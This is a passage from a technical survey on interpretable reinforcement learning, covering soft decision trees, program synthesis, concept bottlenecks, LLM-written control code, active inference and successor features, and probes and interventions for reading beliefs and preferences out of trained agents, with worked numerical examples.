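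μ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−α(β·*x* − φ))

where β·*x* is a weighted sum of the inputs, φ is a threshold and α sets how sharp the split is. The tree follows both branches at once and mixes their answers. If μ is 0.7 and the two leaves push left with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the tree pushes left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Every number in the tree now affects every action a little, so policy gradients can train all of them.

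They recommend policy gradients over Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and then picks the best. In a row of four positions with rewards in the middle two, the agent should move right from positions 1 and 2 and left from positions 3 and 4, so the best threshold for switching direction is 2.5. The Q-learning update fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was correct, so training could stall at a wrong one. The policy-gradient update fell to zero only at about 2.47.

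A soft tree is no easier to read than a small network, so Silva and colleagues harden it after training. They keep only the input with the largest weight at each node, rescale the threshold to match, and make each leaf always choose its most likely action. This can change what the policy does. For example, a node might give the pole's angle a weight of 1 and its angular speed a weight of 0.9, with a threshold of 0.1. If the pole leans by 0.2 but is already swinging back at 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07, below the threshold. The hardened node compares only the angle, 0.2, with the threshold and takes the opposite branch.

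*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes a conversion that keeps the weighted sums. It trains the tree with sigmoids at a low temperature, such as 0.01, which makes them almost steps, and then "freezes" the tree by replacing each sigmoid with a true step. Freezing changes little, but the low temperature brings back the gradient problem. At 0.01, the sigmoid's slope is 25 at the threshold and only 0.0045 a tenth of a unit away, so most observations contribute almost no gradient to the node. Weighted sums are also harder to read than single comparisons, as *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) points out.

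The trees in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) test one input at each node but put a short linear formula at each leaf, so they can set quantities such as engine throttle. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which keeps the tree hard throughout training. Methods of this kind can use the hard split to compute the action and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that a conversion step after training creates a mismatch between the policy that was optimised and the one people read, and SYMPOL has no such step.

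### Searching for a program

A program can do things that are awkward in a tree, such as adding up recent measurements. Verma and colleagues define a small programming language for policies and, for each task, a sketch that limits which programs the search may consider. Together, these define what counts as readable. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between controllers of a common engineering type. Such a controller responds to the gap between a measurement and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the measurement is changing.

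The search starts from a trained network. It looks for programs that imitate the network well, tries them on the track, and begins with the one that earns the most reward. In each round, it runs the current program and, like VIPER, adds the situations the program encounters to its test cases. It lists programs with a similar structure, trying shorter ones first, and tunes the numbers in each. It then moves to the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. Imitation guides the search because small edits to a program can change the reward erratically, whereas closeness to the network's outputs is a simpler target.

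The acceleration program that this search found comes to the following, slightly rewritten:

*target* = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40

*acceleration* = 3.97 × (*target* − *rpm*) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous *rpm* − latest *rpm*)

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, track position and engine speed (*rpm*), and anyone can work out what it will do. For example, if the car is on the centre line and the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the first term is about 0.08, the last is about −0.49, and the sum of gaps adds very little. The total is negative, so the program stops accelerating even though the engine is still below its target speed.

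The program is completely readable, but it fits two explanations of why the target is lower away from the centre line. The car may be harder to control there, in which case the 0.40 reflects something like a belief about the track. But the reward also depended on the car's position, so the lower target may instead reflect a preference for staying near the centre.

Sometimes no program in the language can match the network. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes a successor method, PROPEL, which addresses this "representation gap" by training the network to stay close to what a program can express.

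Another way to find a program is to train a weighted mixture of all the candidate programs by gradient and then extract one. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows how this can fail. If training ends with four candidates weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, extracting the first discards 60% of the mixture that earned the reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated four-legged robot's performance collapsed when the program was extracted, and further training did not restore it.

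DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are. The entropy *H* of the four weights above is 1.28. The largest weight is always at least e^−*H*, so if training reduces the entropy to 0.05, extraction discards at most 1 − e^−0.05, or about 5%, of the mixture. Hu and colleagues aim for a small positive entropy because, with a target of zero, training can settle on a poor program before exploring better ones.

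For CartPole, DiPRL found a single line:

push left if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular speed > 0, otherwise push right

Santana's CartPole network with eight weights has almost the same form as the program. Subtracting the four weights for one action from the four for the other gives a formula with four terms, whose sign determines the direction of the push. The program only adds a constant, so it is no more informative about what the agent believes or prefers.

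### Limiting the number of formulas

Larger networks can also, in principle, be written in a readable form. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its total input unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. We could therefore write the network as a tree that checks whether each unit is on, one at a time, and then applies the matching formula at the leaf.

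*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) works through an example network with two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit's total is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1, and the network's score is 1 minus the first unit's output plus the second's. If both units are off, the score is 1 whatever the inputs are. If only the first is on, the score is 1 − (2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1) = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂. The tree has seven nodes: one for the first unit, two for the second and four leaves. Each node starts a smaller tree that is also a policy, and Alikhasi and Lelis reuse these sub-policies to help agents learn new tasks.

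In general, a network with one hidden layer of *d* ReLU units equals a tree with 2^(*d*+1) − 1 sub-policies, one for each node. That is 2,047 for ten units and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Many of the leaves are unreachable because no input could turn on the combination of units they require. With only four inputs, as in CartPole, 64 units can divide the possible inputs into at most 679,121 regions, but nobody could read a tree with that many leaves. A person can understand a policy written as a tree only if the tree is small and its questions are about things that mean something to the reader.

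Wabartha and Pineau found that these regions matter in practice. Even a small policy network used a different linear formula at almost every step, with about 950 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so each formula explains almost nothing beyond one action. Their alternative, the HyperCombinator, has a fixed number of linear formulas, such as 8 or 64. At each step a network selects one of them, and that formula alone computes the action from measurements such as joint angles. With 8 formulas, an engineer can print them all in a table and watch which one the agent uses as it moves.

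Training again combines a discrete choice with a smooth gradient. The selector sometimes ends up using only one formula, so Wabartha and Pineau also reward it for using the whole set.

However, the selector is itself a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and over two million weights. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the choice of formula stays opaque. A measurement can have a coefficient of zero in the chosen formula and still be the reason the selector chose it. For example, if a HyperCombinator learned the two-door task with one formula for each door, the selector alone would decide which door to open, and the table would show only that the agent can open either one.

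Deproost and colleagues replace the selector with a lookup. Their method stores example states, each with its own linear formula, and applies the formula of the example nearest to the current state. It starts with a single formula trained to copy a network. It then finds states that are far from the stored example and in which the formula's action scores poorly on the network's value estimates, and adds new examples there. A person can check which example is nearest, but because distance combines many different measurements, that example may not resemble the current state in any way the person would recognise.

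### Deciding from named concepts

All these methods need inputs that people can interpret. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong trees the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the pixels on the screen. A tree that tested whether pixel 3,041 was brighter than 0.4 would be easy to follow but uninformative. Glanois and colleagues treat readable inputs as a separate requirement, which the designer can meet by describing the environment in terms of objects and relations or by having the agent extract such a description from images.

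A concept bottleneck extracts named properties from the image inside the policy. A first stage turns the image into a short list of these properties, such as the height of the ball or whether a key is in view, and a second stage chooses the action from that list alone. The first stage learns from labelled examples to give each property its correct value. If the second stage is a small tree or a linear formula, a person can read how the properties determine the action. They can also overwrite a property, for example by marking the key as absent, and see whether the action changes. Such a bottleneck can expose a policy that relies on the wrong object, as happened with an agent that played Pong.

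How reliable the names are depends on how the policy was trained. If the designer leaves out a property that the task requires, a strict bottleneck makes the policy perform worse. A looser bottleneck, which passes on exact decimals and trains both stages on reward, may encode the missing information in the digits of another property, so that the value labelled "height of the ball" also carries other information. Training the first stage separately, or rounding its outputs, limits this.

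One of the bottleneck's properties could also be a belief, such as the probability that the prize is behind the left door. The second stage would then show how the agent acts on that belief. But the designer would have to decide in advance that the belief matters and supply correct values for it during training. Most bottlenecks include only properties visible in the image.

### Policies that language models write

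Researchers have also had language models write policies as ordinary code. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that keeps a pool of 16 Python programs. Each is stored with a short statement of its strategy, its scores, and evidence of its behaviour, such as images of a spacecraft's path as it tries to land. In each round, the search shows the model a few programs, favouring the better ones. The prompt may request a completely different strategy, a program that generalises what the chosen ones have in common, or a repair of a fault visible in the images. The search then runs the new program and keeps it if it ranks among the best 16.

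The images matter because a score shows how well a program did but not what went wrong. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting the model on a lunar lander task. The model improved policies most when the prompt included statistics on past episodes, the ways those episodes failed, and hints about the task. The best policy was a 59-line Python function. It divides the descent into three phases by altitude and fires the main engine whenever the craft falls faster than 1.0 in the high phase, 0.5 in the middle phase or 0.2 near the ground.

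Code like this makes some faults easy to spot. In the simplified version that Guo, Li and colleagues print, the middle phase checks for sideways drift before it checks for tilt. A craft drifting right fires its right engine even when its tilt requires the left one, because the program never reaches the tilt rule. An engineer could swap the two rules without retraining.

The model's comments in the code and its statement of strategy are less reliable than the code because they play no part in choosing an action. They can be wrong in the same way as any explanation added to a black box. The policy's knowledge also no longer comes only from the environment, as it does for a network trained from scratch. The language model was trained on a lot of text about landing spacecraft, so the idea of braking harder near the ground may come from that text, with the reward only selecting among the model's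 suggestions.

The thresholds also do not separate beliefs from preferences. The reward penalises both crashes and fuel use, so a speed limit of 0.2 near the ground may reflect how hard a landing the craft can survive, or how much worse a crash is than a little wasted fuel.

### What a two-line rule leaves out

An agent in the two-door task that thinks both sides equally likely and values both prizes equally has a policy that fits in two lines:

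If the cue points left, open the left door.

If the cue points right, open the right door.

This policy is very easy to read, but agents with many different beliefs and preferences follow it. The cue multiplies or divides an agent's odds on the left door, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 4, so the agent follows the cue whenever *r*, the relative value of a right-hand prize, is between a quarter of and four times the original odds. Any *r* from 0.25 to 4 gives the same two-line policy if *p* is 0.5, and so does any *r* from 1 to 16 if *p* is 0.8.

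The rule contains even less information than the network did. The single unit's bias recorded the difference between ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and ln *r*, but from the rule we can tell only that it lies between −1.386 and 1.386. The exact difference affects how an agent will act when its beliefs change. For example, an agent with *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5 follows the cue, and so does one with *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. If both learn that the prize is on the left 80% of the time, the first will always open the left door, while the second will keep following the cue.

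The designer could require a longer program, with one line for *p*, another for *r*, and a third that computes the choice from them. But naming the two numbers would not ensure that their values were right. A program with *p* = 1/6 and *r* = 1 opens the same doors as one with *p* = 1/2 and *r* = 5, so both earn the same reward, and scoring programs by reward cannot identify the right pair. Something other than the reward has to fix at least one of the two numbers.

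## The case for building agents from separate beliefs and preferences

A designer can store *p* and *r* in different parts of the agent and have a fixed rule compute the action from both. Training may still adjust either part, but nobody has to recover a belief from a number that also contains a preference.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make the boldest version of this case in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. They argue that giving an agent an explicit model of its world at one level "dissolves the explainability problem", because anyone can inspect what the agent believes and how its beliefs change. The designer labels each factor in the model, so a person can see what it contributes to a decision. All seven authors list the research lab of VERSES, a company, among their affiliations.

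### Active inference

Active inference began in neuroscience as an account of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has two models. Its prediction model gives the probability of each state and observation that could follow from a series of actions. Its preference model also assigns probabilities to states and observations, but these describe what the agent aims for. An agent that likes prizes might assign a preferred probability of 0.9 to finding a prize and 0.1 to finding an empty room.

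The agent scores each plan, or series of actions, by its expected free energy, *G*. In the form that Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give for observed outcomes,

*G* = D[*Q*(*o*) ‖ *P*(*o*)] + average of H[*P*(*o* | *s*)]

The first term, the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes *Q*(*o*) are from the preferred outcomes *P*(*o*). It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the predicted probability times the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to preferred probability. The second term, the ambiguity, measures how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the state *s*, averaged over the states it expects. A lower *G* is better, and in the simplest version the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^−*G*.

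Suppose that the two-door agent has just received a cue for the left, so that its belief in the left door is 0.8. It values both prizes equally and has the preferences above. There is no ambiguity, because the position of the prize and the choice of door together determine what the agent will find. The risks are

left: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

right: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363

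The agent therefore opens the left door with probability e^−0.044/(e^−0.044 + e^−1.363), or about 0.79.

Now change one number at a time. The second agent below trusts the cue less, and the third cares less about prizes:

| Agent | Belief in left door | Preferred probability of a prize | Risk of left | Risk of right | Probability of opening left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.044 | 1.363 | 0.79 |
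| Trusts the cue less | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.227 | 0.886 | 0.66 |
| Cares less about prizes | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.666 | 0.66 |

The last two agents behave identically after either cue. Their choices depend only on the difference between the two risks, which is (2*q* − 1) × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), where *q* is the belief and *c* the preferred probability of a prize. The belief and the preference still merge, this time into a product, but each agent stores them separately first. An engineer who inspects the two agents can therefore see that one has an unusual belief and the other an unusual preference, and can edit whichever is unusual.

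The agent with *r* = 5 needs a preference model that lists the two prizes as separate outcomes. Its preferred probabilities can be 2/35 for a left-hand prize, 32/35 for a right-hand prize and 1/35 for an empty room. The logarithm of a preferred probability acts as a reward, so compared with an empty room, the left-hand prize is worth ln 2 and the right-hand prize ln 32, which is five times as much. In the single unit, this agent had the same bias as one that expected the prize on the left one time in six, but here the two agents differ in entries labelled separately as beliefs and preferences.

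The preferred probability of 0.9 is a target for the agent to match. If the original agent were certain of finding a prize, its risk would be ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, which is worse than the 0.044 for an 80% chance. A designer who wrote 0.9 to mean that prizes are very good would have unintentionally specified a preference for an empty room one time in ten. Sajid and colleagues point out that an agent maximising reward would instead try to spend all its time in the best state.

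### Curiosity and caution in the decision rule

Ambiguity matters when the agent can choose where to look. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that avoids ambiguity to a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where a glance will show whether the keys are there. They define risk by comparing predicted and preferred states rather than outcomes, but their division into risk and ambiguity is the same.

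At each step, their agent works out its preferences about the future, given what has happened so far. For every plan, it predicts the states and observations that would follow and computes *G*. It then adds up the probabilities of the plans that start with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. A person can inspect the numbers at each stage.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000, and a coloured cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. It goes to the cue, then to the rewarding arm, and is certain to finish with $1,000. They compare it with an agent that maximises expected reward, which has no reason to prefer any first move because each has an average reward of zero.

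The comparison is unfair to reward maximisation, because the second agent looks only one move ahead. Over both moves, going to the cue gives a certain $1,000, while gambling on a top arm gives an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both are worth $1,000 on average, and staying in the middle is worth nothing. A maximiser that planned both moves would therefore leave the middle, and would differ from the active inference agent only in being indifferent between the cue and the gamble.

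Da Costa and colleagues can remove even that difference by charging the reward maximiser $1 for staying in the middle and raising the loss to $1,001. They see the need for such tuning as a weakness of reward functions. But it also means that the formula for *G* makes the agent somewhat cautious and curious whatever its preference model contains, so anyone who wants to know everything the agent's choices serve has to read the decision rule as well as the preferences.

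### Who supplies the labels

In *Active Inference* (April 2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues used a still smaller T-maze to argue that an observer can trace an action back through the agent's preferences to its beliefs. Their agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, with a shock on the other, and an agent that enters either arm can never leave. The agent plans only one move ahead, but it still visits the cue first because the cue removes its uncertainty about where the cheese is.

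Wilson and colleagues tracked how the agent's situation changes by measuring its empowerment, the most information that its choice of action could carry about its next observation. At the start, empowerment is 1 bit, because left and right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal chances, so the agent has only two distinguishable options. In the trap, every action leads to the same observation, so empowerment is zero. After a visit to the cue, the three actions have three different predictable results, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

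The figures depend on how the designer describes the maze. Wilson and colleagues explain that a standard software version records the agent's position, its reward and the context separately, which gives 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

They also fixed the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true maze. The demonstration confirms that a person can follow a decision made from hand-written numbers, but it doesn't test whether a person could follow one made from beliefs the agent had learned.

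Sajid and colleagues built an agent for a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. The agent's model has a variable called context, with one value for "Frisbee at square 8, hole at square 6" and another for the reverse. When the experimenters swapped the Frisbee and the hole, the agent adjusted after a single episode, because it only had to infer that the context had changed. Sajid and colleagues had built these two possibilities into the model, and they accept that finding a suitable model for a harder task may be difficult.

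Suppose an agent had to learn such a variable from pictures instead, and the ice was always darker during training when the Frisbee was at square 8. The variable might come to track the colour of the ice. It would still be called "context", and an engineer who trusted that label would misread it. The error would show only in a lake where the colour of the ice did not match the Frisbee's position in the same way. Somebody therefore has to test whether a learned variable tracks what its label describes.

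Another difficulty is that agents that learn their preferences can come to prefer whatever they happen to encounter often. In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues started agents with no preferences and let them learn some by counting the outcomes they met. Some agents happened to keep falling into the hole, came to prefer it, and then went there on purpose. Others came to prefer the Frisbee in the same way.

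An engineer could see the unwanted preference in the counts, which a policy network does not allow. But a count of how often something has happened is also what one would use to estimate how likely it is. When preferences are learned from such counts, the preference model contains a record of the agent's past, so storing beliefs and preferences separately no longer guarantees that the two models hold different kinds of information.

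### Neural networks inside the parts

The T-maze and the frozen lake are small enough for a table of probabilities. For a robot with a camera, designers usually replace the tables with neural networks. One network turns the image into internal variables, another predicts how these will change, and others may estimate *G* so that the agent doesn't have to check every plan. Researchers call this deep active inference. An engineer can still see which network makes the predictions and which numbers express the preferences, which narrows the search for a belief to one part of the agent. But the contents of the prediction network are as distributed as those of any other neural network, so the engineer still has to interpret it.

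In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (January 2026) went further and removed the model of how states change. They note that most practical active inference agents had learned an explicit world model, and that the approach had not brought major practical gains to reinforcement learning. Their method instead builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the probability distribution of the returns that may follow an action, not only their average. A network predicts the quantiles of this distribution directly from the state and the action. The agents ranked best on average in each of three sets of control tasks.

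A distribution of returns preserves some information that an average loses. With *r* = 5 and a left cue, the average return from the right-hand door is 1, which could also mean a guaranteed prize worth 1. The distribution gives 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, so both the belief and the preference are visible. This works because the task is short. Over a longer episode, a return of 5 might come from one prize worth 5 or from five prizes worth 1, and the distribution would not distinguish between them. Akgül and colleagues made active inference more competitive by giving up the explicit predictions that were supposed to make it readable.

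### Describing an existing agent in these terms

Da Costa and colleagues show that any reinforcement learning agent that meets certain assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some prediction model and some preference model. If active inference is general enough, perhaps nobody needs to build agents differently. An engineer might hope to work out these two models from a trained policy network and read the network's beliefs and preferences from them.

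The proof starts from the joint probability of everything the agent and its environment might do. The "predictions" are the probabilities of states and observations given a particular plan, and the "preferences" are their probabilities given only the past, without specifying a plan. Da Costa and colleagues assume there are countably many possible histories, and that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment would determine everything the agent observes and does. It follows that the negative logarithm of a plan's probability equals its *G*, so the agent is more likely to follow plans with a low *G*, as an active inference agent would.

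These "preferences" are the outcomes that the agent's behavior tends to produce. For example, an agent might always open the right-hand door in a house where the prize is on the left five times in six. It finds an empty room five times in six, so the rewriting gives it a preferred probability of 5/6 for empty rooms. But the agent may want prizes as much as any other agent and be wrong about where they are, in which case the rewriting has recorded a mistaken belief as a preference.

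Da Costa and colleagues say that they are not describing the agent's own representations. The two models they derive describe the agent, and other pairs would fit the same behaviour. If an engineer changed the preferences in that description, the network would act as before, because it does not compute its actions from them. This suggests testing whether a model is the agent's own by changing it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

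### Predicted outcomes and preference weights

Successor features pass this test without requiring the agent to plan. The designer chooses a list of features that might matter, such as prizes found on the left and prizes found on the right, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For each state and action, the agent learns what discounted total of each feature to expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is

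*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ₁(*s*, *a*)*w*₁ + ψ₂(*s*, *a*)*w*₂ + …

where the ψ are the expected totals, called successor features, and the *w* are the preference weights.

After a left cue, the two-door agent expects (0.8, 0) from the left door and (0, 0.2) from the right one. Its weights are (1, *r*), so the left door scores 0.8 and the right door 0.2*r*. With *r* = 5, the right door scores higher, at 1 to 0.8. An engineer can change the 5 to a 1, and the agent will follow the cue without retraining. If the agent instead came to trust the cue less, the predictions would change to (0.65, 0) and (0, 0.35) while the weights stayed the same.

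In longer tasks, the predictions also depend on what the agent plans to do later, so they are less purely beliefs about the world. For the agent that earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on the sand, the successor feature for time on the sand is 8.8 if the agent moves there from the hard ground. It is 7.9 if the agent stays on the hard ground for one step and then follows its old policy, which heads for the sand.

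Now suppose the sand becomes dangerous, and the engineer changes its weight from 1 to −1. The agent compares −8.8 with −7.9 and rightly stays where it is. But the 7.9 is a prediction of how much time the agent will spend on the sand if it follows its old habits. If it keeps off the sand, that time will be zero, so the true value of staying is 0. The predictions will reflect the old preference until the agent learns new ones.

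The features also need a fixed meaning. If a network learns both the features and the weights from reward alone, their scale is as arbitrary as that of a ReLU unit. For the right-hand door, the network might store a prediction of 1 and a weight of 1 where the designer expected 0.2 and 5. Both pairs give a score of 1, so the belief can no longer be separated from the preference. The designer can prevent this by defining the features in advance and checking the predictions against how often the events happen.

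### Networks that report their beliefs

A less drastic change is to keep an ordinary network but make it pass its beliefs to the policy in a form people can read. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, April 2026) proposes this for RWKV, a type of network that compresses everything it has seen into a memory of fixed size. The policy receives only a running estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, instead of the memory itself, which it would normally receive.

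Xiao tried the idea in a small task, with a simplified stand-in for RWKV. A hidden label is either +1 or −1, and the agent observes it with random noise added, which is stronger in some episodes than in others. The agent can guess the label, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or lose 0.05 to wait for another observation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a first observation of 0.8 makes it practically certain that the label is +1. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the probability is only about 75%, and it is worth waiting. The agent therefore needs to keep track of its uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

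The policy with the readable channel earned about the same return as one that read an unlabelled memory. Xiao also trained a version whose two numbers had to match the correct probabilities from the simulator. That version made its guesses sooner, but when the noise was stronger than in training, it earned a slightly lower return than the ordinary readable policy (0.634 against 0.650). This difference is weak evidence because each version had only three training runs. Still, the experiment gives no sign that making the numbers more accurate as beliefs makes the agent better at its task.

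A network can also report a belief that it does not use. Albarracin and colleagues suggest adding a language model to describe an agent's beliefs in ordinary words. Like the comments in a program, that description would not affect the agent's actions, so it could be wrong. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz tried to solve this problem in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) by training an agent to depend on its own reports.

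The agent moves around five simulated rooms, which it sees in first-person view. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with a nonsense name such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent has to find the one it is told to collect. The names usually stay in place from one trial to the next, but one time in ten they are shuffled, so the agent has to remember where each name was and notice when this changes. A decoder, a small added network, reads the agent's memory and outputs which room the agent believes each name is in. Training compares these outputs with the true locations.

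Roy and colleagues call a report correlationally faithful if the agent behaves as one would expect from the report, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary decoder's reports can't be causally faithful, because they don't affect the agent's actions. Feeding the report back into the network made almost no difference, since the memory already contained the same information and the network could choose actions without using the report.

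So Roy and colleagues sometimes reset the agent's memory during training. In the most successful version, each training step had a 3% chance of returning the memory to its state at the start of the episode, leaving only the latest report. To keep earning reward, the agent had to write reports that it could use after a reset, and learn to act on them. Roy and colleagues then tested the agents by inserting a false report that put the required duck in a random room. Agents trained with resets went to that room far more often than agents with ordinary decoders did. Reports in the form of sentences also worked, though less well.

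This is much better evidence than a label, but Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory to insert a report, so the test shows only that the agent relies on the report when it has nothing else to go on. In normal operation its memory is intact, and it could still act on something there that the report leaves out. The reports also cover only where the ducks are. Xiao's agent and this one both reveal beliefs, while their preferences stay spread over the weights that turn those beliefs into actions. Roy and colleagues think the method could extend to goals, given suitable training data, but goals, unlike duck positions, may have no true answer to train against.

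### Beliefs fitted to human decisions

The same separation can help describe people, who have no accessible weights. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) introduces Interpole, a method for analysing records of decisions, such as those doctors make when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. It describes the decision-maker in two parts. The first is a process for updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. The second is a set of boundaries that divide the possible beliefs into regions, each with its own most likely action. For example, a strong belief that a patient has mild cognitive impairment might fall in the region for ordering a particular test.

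Each action *a* has a central point μₐ among the possible beliefs, and the probability of choosing it with belief *b* is proportional to

e^−η‖*b* − μₐ‖²

The agent is more likely to take an action when its belief is closer to that action's central point, and a larger η makes the choice more consistent. In the two-door task, if the central points are (1, 0) for the left door and (0, 1) for the right, the boundary between the two choices is at a belief of 0.5. With *r* = 5, the agent needs a belief of 5/6 before it opens the left door. Moving the right door's central point to (2/3, 1/3) moves the boundary to 5/6.

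A boundary can depend on more than a preference. The boundary of 5/6 reveals *r* = 5 only because the two-door task ends after one choice. In the tiger problem, the point at which the agent stops listening also depends on the penalty for listening and how reliable listening is. Hüyük and colleagues accept this because they want to explain individual actions and regard a reward function as too abstract for that. Their method also doesn't assume that people choose optimally, an assumption needed to infer a preference from a boundary.

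Interpole estimates the beliefs and the boundaries together, so an error in one could compensate for an error in the other. Fitting the beliefs to the recorded test results as well as the recorded decisions reduces this risk, but it also pulls the estimated beliefs towards the truth. If a doctor's view of how a disease progresses is badly wrong, the estimate will be a compromise between the view that explains the doctor's decisions and the view that explains what happened to the patients.

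### A decision rule written by hand

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues propose another division in what they call aspiration-based designs. The agent learns a world model, possibly with a neural network, but people write the decision rule in ordinary code and training never changes it. The user gives the agent an aspiration, such as an expected amount of some quantity, and the rule chooses actions that would meet it, without maximising anything. Because there are often many ways to meet the aspiration, further rules can favour the safer ones. They propose this partly because they fear that an agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective will push it to a harmful extreme.

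Suppose the two-door agent receives an aspiration of 0.6 prizes on average. After a left cue it expects 0.8 prizes from the left door and 0.2 from the right, so it can meet the aspiration by opening the left door two times in three. If its belief in the left door falls to 0.65, it has to open that door five times in six to reach the same average. Someone watching the agent would see it follow the cue more often and might conclude that it trusted the cue more. Someone reading the stored numbers would see that the belief had fallen from 0.8 to 0.65 and that the aspiration was still 0.6.

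An engineer can read the rule however complicated the world model becomes, and can change the aspiration without retraining anything. The belief is harder to check. If the world model is a network that learned from camera images, the engineer can see that it predicts 0.65, but would have to interpret the network to find out which features of the image led to that number.

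## The case for reading networks after training

Readable policies and agents built from labelled parts both require decisions before training starts. An engineer who receives a finished network can no longer make those decisions, and many of the most capable policies are ordinary networks. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should work on such networks as they are. They use "direct interpretability" to mean explaining a trained network from the network itself, without constraining its design or extracting a simpler model from it. This excludes VIPER, which starts with a trained network but extracts a decision tree from it.

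They argue mainly that policies designed to be readable scale poorly, often losing performance and adapting badly to complex tasks, especially when many agents interact. They think copying a large network into a tree has similar problems, and that a fixed, readable design can miss behaviour that emerges during training. The paper is a call to other researchers and contains no experiments. They also concede that nobody has a correct explanation to check a proposed one against, that some methods produce convincing but false explanations, and that many of the resulting measures predict little.

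### Probes, baselines and interventions

Spreading a quantity over many units does not hide it completely. If several units each carry part of it, a weighted sum of their activations can put it back together, and a computer can find suitable weights. A probe is a small classifier trained to do this for a chosen concept, such as whether the cue pointed left. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* the score

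*w*ₖ · *g*

where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights for that answer, and it picks the answer with the highest score.

A probe may succeed by computing the answer itself, even if the network never computed it. If the activations still contain most of the camera image, a large probe could learn to detect an object that the policy doesn't detect. Researchers therefore keep the probe small and train another one on the raw observation as a baseline. If the probe does much better on the activations, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to detect the object.

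Even then, the policy may not use what the probe finds. The two-door agent with a bias of −1.609 opens the right-hand door whatever the cue, yet a probe could read the cue perfectly from the agent's total, which is −0.223 after a left cue and −2.996 after a right one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the same distinction between a property that is present in a network and one that the network uses.

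To find out whether a policy uses a concept, a researcher has to change its activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If the cue points right and we replace the agent's total with the total from a left cue, the agent still opens the right-hand door, so the cue makes no difference to its choice. But this kind of intervention can mislead. If we add 3 to the total after a left cue, the total becomes 2.777 and the agent opens the left-hand door. This shows that the total determines which door the agent opens, but not that the cue does, because no cue could have produced a total of 2.777.

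A network can contain information that it often fails to use. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that move around a five-by-five grid and see only the neighbouring cells. A linear probe on the activations ranked the four possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to the goal, given what it had seen so far. Depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of the situations tested. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%.

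Pushing the activations in the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. One possible reason is that a probe can use any activations that correlate with the concept, including ones that later layers ignore. Luo and colleagues found a different direction by presenting the same situation twice, once with a cell marked as blocked and once with it free, and measuring how the activations changed as the values of the moves changed. Adding changes of this kind shifted the agents' preferences among the moves more reliably, particularly in later layers.

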